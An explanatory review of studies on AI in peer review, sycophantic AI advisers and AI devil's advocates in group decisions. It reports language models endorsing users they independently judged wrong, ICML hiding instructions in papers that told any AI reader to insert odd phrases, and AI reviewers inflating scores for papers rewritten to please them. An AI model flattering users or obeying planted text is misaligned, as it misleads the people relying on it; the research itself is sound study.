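At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for the 2027 conference, whose reviews came out in November 2026. Gusev also worked out the effect on sets of three reviews of the same paper.

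| Average number of problems | ICLR 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| In each review | 7.20 | 7.31 |
| Shared by two reviews | 0.61 | 1.10 |
| New in the third review | 6.12 | 5.46 |
| Different problems in all three reviews | 19.92 | 18.98 |

The overlap nearly doubled, but from a low level. A third reviewer still found more than five problems that the other two had missed, about 11% fewer than a year earlier. The reviews that chairs receive are somewhat less varied than before, but still far from identical.

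AI seems to be part of the reason. Among pairs of reviews of the same ICLR paper in those two years, overlap was 4.5 percentage points higher when a detector had flagged both reviews than when it had flagged neither. The gap was similar at ICML and NeurIPS, the other two leading machine-learning conferences, and slightly larger across five groups of scientific journals.

Gusev ruled out two simpler explanations for most of this gap. One was that Luna matches problems more easily when an AI has worded them, but when Luna polished pairs of older human reviews, their overlap rose by only 0.5 points. The other was that the detector picks out people who make obvious points with or without AI, but among reviews written before ChatGPT, those with the highest detector scores overlapped no more than the others.

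These checks don't prove that AI caused the repetition, because reviewers who use AI may also be more hurried or less expert. Overlap also rose among unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%, which accounts for 3.7 points of the 9.3-point rise in the average. Some of these reviewers may have put an AI's points in their own words, which no detector would flag.

The number of ICLR papers with at least three reviews also doubled in a year, and the 2027 review form asked for "critical weaknesses" where the previous one had asked for "weaknesses". The new wording could have steered reviewers toward the same main problems, even though they listed as many weaknesses as before.

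The counts are also somewhat uncertain, because Gusev checked Luna's lists of problems against human work but could check the grouping only against three other AI models. On a smaller sample, the rise between 2026 and 2027 was 7.9 to 9.6 points using those models, compared with 7.0 using Luna.

Gusev measured similarity in roughly the way Baumann and colleagues had, and found that it hardly changed between 2026 and 2027, while repeated problems became much more common. Whole-review similarity is therefore a poor guide to whether reviewers raise the same objections.

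### ICML's experiment with an AI ban

The best evidence on how AI affects reviews comes from a randomized experiment at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where submissions had nearly quadrupled in three years. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes two policies that the conference ran side by side in 2026. One banned AI entirely. The permissive one let reviewers use AI to understand a paper and related work and to polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper.

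Authors could require the ban for their papers. The organizers moved a random tenth of the other 16,877 papers to the ban and left the rest under the permissive policy.

| Outcome | AI banned | Limited AI use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

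Only the 7% difference in length was clearly not due to chance. Area chairs also rated the reviews under the permissive policy slightly higher, but about half of that advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for length. An earlier experiment found that adding useless text to a review raised its ratings.

The organizers also randomly assigned a policy to 1,920 reviewers who were willing to work under either. On 940 papers that had reviewers from both groups, the two groups' average scores differed by 0.002 points and their average confidence by 0.004. The permissive group's reviews were about 5.5% longer, and chairs rated the two groups' reviews equally.

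In a survey afterwards, 57.2% of the reviewers who had used AI said it had increased their confidence in their evaluations. But the average confidence ratings they had submitted with their reviews were the same under both policies.

### What rule-breaking does to the comparison

The ban didn't stop people from using AI. In the anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using it, compared with 91.5% of those under the permissive policy. The experiment therefore compared a group in which about a fifth used AI with one in which nine-tenths did, a difference of 69 percentage points instead of 100. If the policy affected reviews only by changing who used AI, then

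effect of using AI = effect of the policy / difference in AI use

Dividing by 0.69 increases the policy's effect on length in the second comparison from 199 characters to about 290. It also widens the margin of error for scores from about 0.07 points in either direction to 0.10. So on the survey's figures, the rule-breaking hardly matters, and using AI in these ways moved the average score by no more than a tenth of a point.

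But 22.5% is probably too low for the reviewers in the experiment. Some people won't admit to breaking a rule even anonymously, and the survey excluded reviewers the conference had caught. Many of those surveyed had asked for the ban, so they had less reason to break it than people who had been willing to accept either policy. Pangram's detector classed 59.0% of reviews as human-written among reviewers who had chosen the ban, but only 47.4% among those who would have accepted either policy and were assigned to the ban.

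Among the randomized reviewers, the detector classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy, a difference of only 12.8 percentage points. Dividing 0.07 by 0.128 gives a margin of about 0.55 points. An effect of half a point would be large, because papers' average scores typically differ by about 0.7. The detector misses reviewers who used AI only to understand a paper, so the real difference in AI use was probably larger than 12.8 percentage points, but it may well have been smaller than 69.

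To catch reviewers who broke the ban on AI, the conference also hid instructions in the papers for any AI reading them to include two odd phrases in its output. This caught 398 reviewers, and the organizers rejected 497 papers that those reviewers had submitted. But the same method flagged only 2.9% of reviews under the permissive policy, where nearly everyone reported using AI, so it would have missed most violations of the ban.

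The experiment mainly tests AI help with reading and writing, because even the permissive policy forbade reviewers to ask an AI for a paper's weaknesses or have it draft the review. This restriction matters more than how many people broke the ban. Under the permissive policy, 14.8% of reviewers still admitted using AI to identify strengths or weaknesses, and 24.2% admitted brainstorming feedback or questions with it. Even if nobody under the ban did either, the two groups differed by only 15 to 24 percentage points in the behavior most likely to make reviews repeat each other.

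### Do the findings conflict?

Reviews at ICML may have become more repetitive despite the null result, because Kim and colleagues didn't measure whether reviewers raised the same problems. In the invented example of the training paper, three reviewers might each give a score of 3 whether they all noticed the small models or each found a different flaw. The average would be the same, but the chair would learn much less if they had all noticed the same flaw. An equal acceptance rate also doesn't show that chairs chose equally good papers.

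The studies also concern different uses of AI. Gusev's test with polished reviews suggests that the help ICML allowed would barely increase overlap, so the two studies agree on this point. The larger worry is reviewers who let an AI do the criticizing, which ICML prohibited under both policies.

Gusev found that, among accepted ICML papers, overlap rose from 8.4% in 2025, when the conference banned AI for all reviewers, to 11.6% in 2026. This doesn't show that the permissive policy caused the increase, since the conference changed its review form at the same time and the public record doesn't include which policy each reviewer followed. The organizers have that information and could count repeated problems in the two randomized groups.

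### What AI reviewers notice

The harm from the repetition depends on how good the displaced criticism would have been, and human reviewers miss a lot. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a flaw that researchers had planted in a paper, while GPT-4 could spot some flaws of this kind. Baumann and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which about half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from different reviewers.

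AI reviewers have tended to be too lenient with weak papers. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analyzed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs. AI-assisted reviews gave weak ICLR papers scores 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did on a ten-point scale, but the two gave good papers similar scores. When GPT-4o wrote the whole review, it gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7. Reviewers who used AI therefore seem to have corrected much of its leniency.

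GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones do better. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026), three models reviewed 300 ICLR 2026 papers, and all three gave higher scores to accepted papers than to rejected ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were about as strict as human reviewers on rejected papers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was more generous. But human reviewers gave higher scores to the papers the conference chose for talks than to other accepted papers, and none of the models did.

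The comparison favors the humans, because their scores had helped determine those decisions. A result from Baumann and colleagues has the same problem. In random pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. But chairs had read these reviews before deciding, and may have discounted the ones that looked AI-written. The gap also narrowed, to 80% against 75%, for papers with at least two reviews of each type.

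More worryingly, authors can exploit what AI reviewers have in common. Baumann and colleagues had an AI rewrite 60 papers to appeal to reviewers, without any new experiments. AI reviewers scored the rewrites 0.45 points out of 10 higher on average, and scores rose with both GPT and Claude models. Some rewrites included invented results. The researchers didn't test the rewrites on people, who might have been fooled too, but a panel of people with different tastes is harder to win over with a single trick.

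AI and human reviews also raise different issues. In Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's study, the AI reviews more often criticized papers for missing comparisons with other methods, and the human reviews for computing costs. In 2026, another large conference, AAAI, gave authors a review labeled as AI-generated in addition to the human ones. Survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising points that nobody had considered. But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and make technical errors.

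When a conference openly adds an AI review, the chair gets another critique and can weigh it knowing that an AI wrote it. But when reviewers submit an AI's objections under their own names, the chair can't tell how many independent critiques the paper has received.

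## Experiments on people advised by an agreeable AI

Someone who asks an AI assistant whether they treated a friend badly may get no objections, while authors at a machine-learning conference get them whether they want them or not. Researchers can test how an assistant's agreement affects people by changing its instructions to make it more or less agreeable.

### What strangers say and what assistants say

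*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models agree with people too readily, in part by comparing their responses with human verdicts from r/AmITheAsshole. In this Reddit community, people describe a conflict and other members vote on whether they were in the wrong. The researchers gave 11 language models 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases.

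Fortune (2026) describes one case, a dispute over litter in a park without trash bins. A popular Reddit reply said the lack of bins was intentional, because visitors should take their trash with them.

The models' approval was often harder to recognize than plain praise. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. It never said the user was right, and its tone was almost academic.

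Cheng and colleagues also used 3,027 general requests for advice. People endorsed the asker's action in 39% of these, while the models endorsed it in about 87% on average, a difference of 48 percentage points. A third set had 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a document. The models endorsed the act in 47% of these, but this set had no human responses for comparison.

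The study's best-known result is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The 49% seems to be a difference in percentage points, since the gaps in the two sets with a human baseline were 48 and 51 points. On the general requests, the models endorsed the user more than twice as often as people did.

The Reddit baseline is 0% because the researchers selected only posts where Reddit had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so a model that honestly disagreed with Reddit would look sycophantic. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) reports that 200 people who read similar posts judged the poster to be in the wrong only 61.9% of the time. Even when the top Reddit comment and an AI model had both faulted the poster, readers cleared the poster 27% of the time. Ordinary readers would therefore not have scored 0% either, but they would probably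 have scored well below 51%.

### One conversation about a conflict

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts posted on Reddit. The Reddit community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all four, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read a reply that either endorsed their behavior or disapproved of it. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their behavior.

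Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows the differences in ratings between people who got the agreeable reply and people who got the disapproving one.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
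| Imagined conflict, reply credited to a person or an AI | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had met with disapproval, 75% apologized or admitted fault in their messages, compared with 50% of those who had met with agreement.

A warm, informal tone didn't change either rating, so content mattered more than friendliness. People trusted the same reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it swayed them just as much. The effect was stronger among people who considered their adviser objective, and participants often called the agreeable chatbots "objective" or "fair".

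In the third experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault. The agreeable chatbot took the user's side regardless, so users' added confidence didn't depend on whether they were right. Some of them may have been, but a source that makes everyone more certain is bad for calibration.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral group, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from agreement raising people's conviction and how much from disapproval lowering it. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies but found that people often took them for mild approval.

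A later experiment suggests that disapproval may explain much of the effect Cheng and colleagues found. For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,099 people talk to either a sycophantic AI or a neutral one about conflicts with another person. After one conversation, the sycophantic group blamed the other person no more than the neutral group did, and considered that person's perspective no less. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so both results can be right.

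If disapproval did much to keep people's judgment sharp, someone who swapped a critical forum for a perfectly neutral assistant would lose that benefit, even though the assistant never flattered them.

### More extreme and more certain

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that measured whether conversations with AI made people more extreme or more sure of themselves. The experiments involved 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Researchers can measure these changes even though political opinions rarely have an agreed right answer.

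Chatbots instructed to validate users left them with more extreme and more certain opinions than comparison conversations did, according to Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*. These users also rated themselves higher on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. PsyPost reports that people enjoyed the chatbots because of the validation and that the researchers warn of AI "echo chambers".

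Users' opinions became no less extreme when chatbots disagreed with them. Users also enjoyed these chatbots less and were less inclined to use them again, so replacing agreeable chatbots with ones that disagree isn't an obvious remedy.

The effect of ordinary assistants on their users is less clear. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the same research found that standard models had no effect on political attitudes, and that models instructed to agree or disagree had only occasional effects. The experiments show what a very agreeable chatbot can do, but how much this matters in daily life depends on how agreeable ordinary assistants are.

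### Objections to the measurements

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the human baselines in a letter to Science in July 2026. Meng wrote that popular online comments may not reflect how people deal with each other in real life, where "humans are also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). For example, a friend told about the litter in the park might well take the litterer's side.

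In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues replied that the right baseline depends on the role people give the AI, such as adviser, editor or neutral outsider. They had used people with no stake in the conflict as the baseline because many users see AI as neutral, and they got similar results with paid online workers. They said it remains an open question whether close friends would agree more or less than the AI does.

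Strangers with no stake are much like the people who answer on a forum, so they are a good comparison for the claim about adversarial communities, but they are a poor guide to what someone would have heard from their family.

Isley and colleagues raise a different problem with ELEPHANT, a test that Cheng and others developed and many studies use. It scores replies for validating the user's feelings, softening criticism and accepting the user's account of the situation. But people also do these things when they disagree tactfully, and psychologists have found that this kind of receptive language makes disagreements go better.

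To test the overlap, the researchers had an AI rewrite Reddit comments in a more receptive tone without changing the verdict. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases. The rewrites scored much higher for sycophancy, although nearly all still told the poster they were in the wrong. People rated the rewrites 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the poster would be more likely to listen to them.

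An assistant may therefore score high on such a test merely by being polite. The objection applies less to the 51% figure, which counts endorsements of what the person did.

### How newer models score

The 11 models in Cheng and colleagues' study are now old. Newer ones do well on some tests and badly on others, partly because the tests measure different things.

Isley and colleagues had models judge the same conflict twice, once as the user told it and once in a neutral third-person version. They scored each model from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant it was equally lenient toward the user in both versions. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash all scored between 0.47 and 0.50. An older open model, Llama 4 Scout, leaned slightly toward the user at 0.56.

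*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares a model's independent judgment of a case with what it tells the user. When GPT-5 had independently judged that the user was in the wrong, it told the user otherwise 40.6% of the time, compared with 27.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models may have improved on earlier ones, but the difference in method could also explain much of the gap. A third-person version of a case still contains only the facts the user chose to mention, so comparing the two versions can't show whether a model relies too heavily on one-sided accounts.

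Another test presents each side of a conflict to a model in a separate conversation and checks whether the model clears both people of blame. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini, with no special instructions, cleared both people in 24.6% of 1,591 conflicts.

Most researchers also test models through an API, the interface for software developers, rather than through the apps that the public uses. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, sent the same requests to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek through both and found that the apps were generally more sycophantic. In the most extreme comparison, the odds of a sycophantic reply were 7.56 times as high in the app, enough to raise a rate of 50% to 88%.

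Three of the four measures use ELEPHANT's scoring of how a reply treats the user, so the apps might just be more tactful. The fourth counts how often a model clears both sides, regardless of tone. By that measure, DeepSeek was much less sycophantic in its app (43%) than through the API (82.3%).

Sycophancy looks milder in real conversations. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled a million conversations and found about 38,000 in which people wanted advice about their own lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of these. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. It was 18% when users objected to what Claude had said and 9% when they didn't.

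These rates can't be compared directly with the 51% from Reddit, because most people who ask for advice haven't done anything that strangers would condemn. Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship problems in which users push back. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic on relationship questions about half as often as Opus 4.6. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that in the company's later audits, Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10. Anthropic is grading its own products, but the results suggest that developers can reduce the problem when they try.

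Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, on 60 requests for help with a decision. Every model gave more arguments for the option the user was leaning toward than against it, and this form of sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024. Newer models may give fairer verdicts on who was in the wrong while still mostly arguing for what the user already favors.

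### Three weeks with an agreeable adviser

Ibrahim and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 people to test whether people begin to turn to AI instead of each other, which a single conversation can't show. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o and differed only in how they responded to the user's opinions. The sycophantic one affirmed them, while the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides. A second step removed any validating language that remained in the neutral chatbot's replies.

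In the first study, 228 people said what they would want from a conversation about a personal problem, some with a person close to them and others with an AI. People wanted much more emotional support and recognition of their strengths from a friend or relative than from an AI. They wanted practical advice and new perspectives as much from an AI as from a friend or relative.

In the second study, 391 people discussed a problem with one of the two chatbots. They felt that the sycophantic one gave no better information but more emotional support, recognition and certainty about what to do, all of which people usually look for from those close to them.

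In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice, then discussed their problem with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make this person understand them, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small (0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations), but the second is close to displacement, because someone who feels they have discussed a problem enough has less reason to mention it to anyone who might object.

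The fourth study, the longest, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, a challenging AI that questioned their views, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each. They chose from 16 topics, each about someone who had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

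Each week, participants said how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. They still preferred friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group, a small effect (0.19 standard deviations). If we picked one person at random from each group, the one from the sycophantic group would have the weaker preference for friends and family about 55% of the time.

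The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its social contact, rating it 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. People in both groups felt better understood by other people than by their chatbot, but the gap was 0.56 points in the neutral group and only 0.13 in the sycophantic one. The smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction between the groups, but the researchers didn't vary the gap separately, so it may not be the cause.

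The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and was no less intellectually humble, meaning willing to accept that its opinions might be wrong. Participants felt more certain of their views after talking to the sycophantic AI than after talking to the challenging one, but not significantly more than after talking to the neutral one. The difference again seems to come more from the challenging AI than from the sycophantic one.

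This trial is the best available test of whether an AI's agreeableness draws people away from each other. It found a small change in what people say they would do, but it didn't observe whom they actually asked. It also can't show whether using an AI at all leads people to turn to it instead of another person. The weekly question was about the participant's own chatbot, so the group without one couldn't answer it, and the trial could only compare one kind of AI with another.

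The setting could have made the effect larger or smaller than it would be in normal life. The researchers picked topics on which agreement was likely to do harm, and they paid people to keep talking. But the chatbot forgot everything between conversations, while many current assistants remember their users. The share of people who dropped out didn't differ significantly between the groups.

### Which AI people choose

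In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three unlabeled chatbots and then chose the one they most wanted to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. Ibrahim and colleagues don't report how the rest split, but their test statistic implies that 125 people chose one of the other two and 102 chose the other, so either 25% or 20% chose the challenging AI.

People who chose the sycophantic AI tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. All three groups were about equally likely to say their choice gave the most useful advice. A substantial minority therefore likes to be challenged, at least over three turns of conversation, and the majority doesn't seem to have mistaken agreement for good advice.

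Naveed and Fain found a similar preference when the alternative was less confrontational. They told one version of GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. When simulated users pressed it to accept wrong answers, it ended up right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default version. But when 200 people discussed policy questions with these and two more flattering versions, they rated the accurate version about 0.8 points lower than the default for respect on a five-point scale. They also found it less satisfying and trusted it less.

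However, people didn't like the flattering versions any better than the default. Similarly, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants considered a more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than a normal one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this last difference could be due to chance.

These results are consistent with each other if assistants are already about as agreeable as most people like. Developers would then gain nothing by adding flattery but could lose customers by removing it. Cheng and colleagues' participants were likewise 13% more willing to return to the agreeable AI, though the study compared it only with one that disapproved of them. It is also unclear whether people disliked the tone of Naveed and Fain's accurate version or how often it agreed, because its instructions changed both. If the problem was mainly tone, Isley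 and colleagues offer a solution. They had Claude and Gemini reach a verdict first and then rewrite it more receptively, which made the replies more tactful without making the verdicts noticeably more lenient. Asking the models only to be receptive had shifted their verdicts toward the user.

### Echoes and the pull toward the middle

If agreeable assistants only echoed their users, people who started on opposite sides would move further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this with 1,510 people and 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and whether to support a policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first chatted for about three minutes with an AI made to resemble ChatGPT.

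The AI was clearly slanted, with 62% of its arguments favoring the user's leaning. Yet chatting with it narrowed the gap between people who leaned opposite ways. Their average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart without a chat and 0.81 apart with one, about a fifth less. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82.3% had expected the gap to grow.

When the researchers told the AI to be more sycophantic, 77% of its arguments favored the user, and the gap between people was about the same as with no chat. The added sycophancy canceled the benefit of chatting but didn't widen the gap.

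The two sides probably came closer together because the AI also told people things they didn't know. On questions with a correct answer, chatting with the normal AI improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The two sides came closer together when the AI stated more facts or gave more opposing arguments. Many users may also expect some flattery and discount it, whereas users in Batista and Griffiths' model take a slanted source at face value. People who used AI less than once a week, and who might be less familiar with its flattery, moved less toward the other side.

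Other research also finds that AI can moderate opinions. Cheng and colleagues cite work in which conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Isley and colleagues cite studies in which receptive chatbots increased intellectual humility and reduced hostility between political camps. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, people changed their opinions at similar rates with the accurate and the flattering versions (36% to 39% of the time), but they lost confidence in 13.9% of discussions with the accurate version and 3.6% with the default version.

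These findings conflict less with the findings of harm than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues compared strong agreement with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a normal assistant with no assistant. The topics also differed. An assistant can provide a lot of information about investing that the user may not have, but its only information about a quarrel is what the user has just told it, so it can add little except an opinion about who is right.

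An assistant that draws everyone toward the same sensible answer causes a different problem, homogenization, or a loss of variety among people's opinions. Suppose one manager wants to launch a product now and another wants to wait a year. If a flattering assistant tells each that their plan is wise, both arrive at the meeting overconfident, but they still bring two plans. A moderating assistant tells each to start with a trial in one city. That may well be better advice, but it leaves nobody to argue for the alternatives or notice the trial's flaws.

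In the pilot-selection experiment described earlier, groups did much better when their members started out disagreeing. An assistant that all the members had consulted beforehand could remove that disagreement, most reliably where it made the same mistake with everyone.

Reducing flattery won't solve this and could make it worse. An assistant that ignores the user's leaning and always gives its own best answer will give everyone much the same answer. Each person may then judge better than before, while the group's mistakes come less from its members' old opinions and more from the assistant.

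Conlon and Schwardmann measured the distance between two groups' average choices. That distance can shrink while people's reasons remain just as varied, so the data don't show how much those reasons converge.

### Why friends are not a review panel

Most of these experiments concern personal advice, and the three-week trial asked about close friends and family, who are an imperfect stand-in for an adversarial community. In Ibrahim and colleagues' first study, close people differed from an AI in the emotional support and recognition that participants wanted from them. Someone who complains to a sister about a colleague may hope she will take their side. She has heard only one version of the story, and disagreeing could make her evening unpleasant.

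Members of a forum or a review panel have fewer obligations to the person than friends do. They can usually see the code or draft, and criticizing it is normal and may even earn them respect. So a person who talks to friends less because of an agreeable AI could lose a good deal of comfort without losing much criticism.

Friends have one advantage over strangers as critics: they may know the colleague in question, or remember that the same thing happened at the last job, and can bring it up without being asked. Ibrahim and colleagues regard such honest pushback as a safeguard against a flattering AI. Their trial didn't measure how much pushback participants normally got from friends, so it doesn't show how much they stood to lose.

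The results may also not carry over to professional work. People find it more painful to hear that they mistreated a partner than that a stock count belongs in a single database. The programmer whose shop was overselling might have happily accepted the correction from anyone, and might not have been drawn to an assistant that withheld it.

Only about 6% of the conversations Anthropic sampled were requests for personal guidance. In 22% of those, people mentioned that they had also sought support from family, friends, professionals or online sources. Anthropic notes that it can't tell from transcripts whom users would have asked instead of Claude. Some may have asked a friend who would also have agreed with them, and others a stranger who wouldn't have.

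## Experiments with an AI dissenter in group decisions

A group can also bring an AI into its discussion and tell it to disagree, so that members keep arguing with each other and have one more critic.

An AI dissenter could work because it has no job or friendships to lose by contradicting the boss, and a member who already disagrees may feel less alone. It could also fail, because an AI's dissent is always assigned, and Nemeth found that assigned human dissenters stimulated less thinking than sincere ones. Members may also find a machine easier to ignore than a colleague, and a timid member might leave the arguing to it.

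### How the AI decides when to object

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) built a GPT-5 system that joins three people in a text chat as they choose one of three candidates for a professorship. The system works in five steps.

1. Every ten seconds, the program checks the chat for new messages.
2. If it finds one, GPT-5 reads the conversation and scores three possible contributions from 0 to 100: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member and a devil's advocate message. The devil's advocate score rises when members agree quickly without considering alternatives. It falls when they are already disagreeing, have no proposal to challenge or have just heard an objection.
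3. If no score exceeds 70, the program posts nothing. Otherwise GPT-5 writes the contribution with the highest score.
4. For a devil's advocate message, GPT-5 names the candidate the group seems to favor, picks a rival and argues for the rival in fewer than 75 words, without inventing facts.
5. The program checks the chat again before posting. If someone has written in the meantime, it discards the message and starts over.

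Suppose two members praise candidate B's publications and funding, and the third replies "B it is". The AI might point out that someone had called candidate A exceptional at teaching and mentoring, and ask whether the group has compared the two.

Other systems time their objections differently. The one in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) objects after about every eight messages, whether or not the group needs it. The one in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) checks each message separately and objects only if the message analyzes the case and supports the position it is meant to oppose.

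All three systems object to whatever view people hold, without first establishing that it is wrong. Córdova and colleagues' AI couldn't see the candidates' ratings, so it would argue just as readily against a group about to choose the right person.

### Arguing with the majority or with another AI

Chiang and colleagues ran the earliest of these experiments. Groups of three predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. For each of eight defendants, members made their own predictions, saw the prediction of an AI model called RiskComp, and discussed the case. The majority's final prediction became the group's decision. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few prior offenses out of RiskComp's training data. In the experiment, RiskComp correctly predicted the outcome for 37.5% of such defendants and 62.5% of the others.

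The experiment had 350 participants in 120 groups and five conditions. One condition had no devil's advocate. In the other four, GPT-3.5 argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the majority's initial opinion, and it either posted three criticisms at the start or took part throughout.

Only the AI that argued against RiskComp throughout made groups significantly more accurate, by 0.135 standard deviations. A right-or-wrong score has a standard deviation of at most about 0.5, so accuracy rose by no more than 7 percentage points, or one extra correct decision in 15. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and since the researchers compared four versions with the control group, it could be due to chance. The groups also didn't become significantly better at rejecting RiskComp's wrong predictions, the skill people overseeing an AI would most need.

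The AI had no significant effect when it argued against the majority, which is closer to what a dissenter does on a forum. Only 17 groups had an AI that did this throughout, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The AI was also GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models and sometimes repeated itself until people stopped responding.

The most accurate groups, whose AI argued against RiskComp throughout, rated their own performance lowest. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful than groups without a devil's advocate did (3.82 against 4.41 out of 5). They wrote about 200 more words than those groups, and Chiang and colleagues suspect that the constant argument was uncomfortable. If so, people who choose critics for pleasant discussion may give up the ones who help them most.

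### Choosing a candidate

Córdova and colleagues found a much larger improvement. Their 414 participants, in 138 groups, knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Each candidate had ten ratings. Everyone in a group saw the same four, and each member saw two more that the others couldn't see. The best candidate had four exceptional ratings and the others had three, but each member's own information pointed to a different candidate.

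| Condition | Groups that voted unanimously for the best candidate |
|---|---|
| No AI | 15 of 46 (32.6%) |
| A private AI for each member | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| One AI posting to the whole group | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |

Participants in the AI groups reported no more mental effort than the others. Those who shared one AI rated it more favorably than those who had private ones. Some participants with private AIs disliked that each member was getting different messages.

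This is good evidence that an AI can help a group decide better without knowing the answer, but the devil's advocacy may have contributed little. The AI also wrote summaries and nudges, and the researchers didn't test the three separately. Almost everyone in the AI conditions saw a summary, while 56% of those with a private AI and 76% of those with a shared one saw a devil's advocate message.

The groups with AI also wrote nearly 60% more messages expressing agreement with a choice, and their odds of voting unanimously for any candidate were more than four times as high. Because a group succeeded only if all three members voted for the best candidate, the AI may have improved results partly by getting people to settle on a choice. In 15 of the groups without AI, every member had seen enough ratings to identify the best candidate, but only nine of those groups voted for that candidate unanimously.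 With AI, 23 of 31 such groups did.

These groups also started with some disagreement, and one member's information already favored the right candidate. A devil's advocate should matter more when everyone prefers the same wrong option, as in the pilot-selection groups that rarely chose correctly.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave groups this harder problem, but with an AI that didn't argue for any choice. They put 1,475 participants in 281 groups, where five people chose one of three cities to host a sporting event. Each person's facts favored the same second-best city. In some groups, GPT-4o encouraged everyone to share what they knew and kept track of each city's pros and cons.

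Groups with the AI mentioned about three more facts than groups without a facilitator, and 61% of them heard something new from every member, compared with 39% of groups without a facilitator. But they chose the best city 23% of the time, compared with 31% for groups without a facilitator and 30% for groups with a human facilitator. The difference between the AI groups and those without a facilitator could be due to chance.

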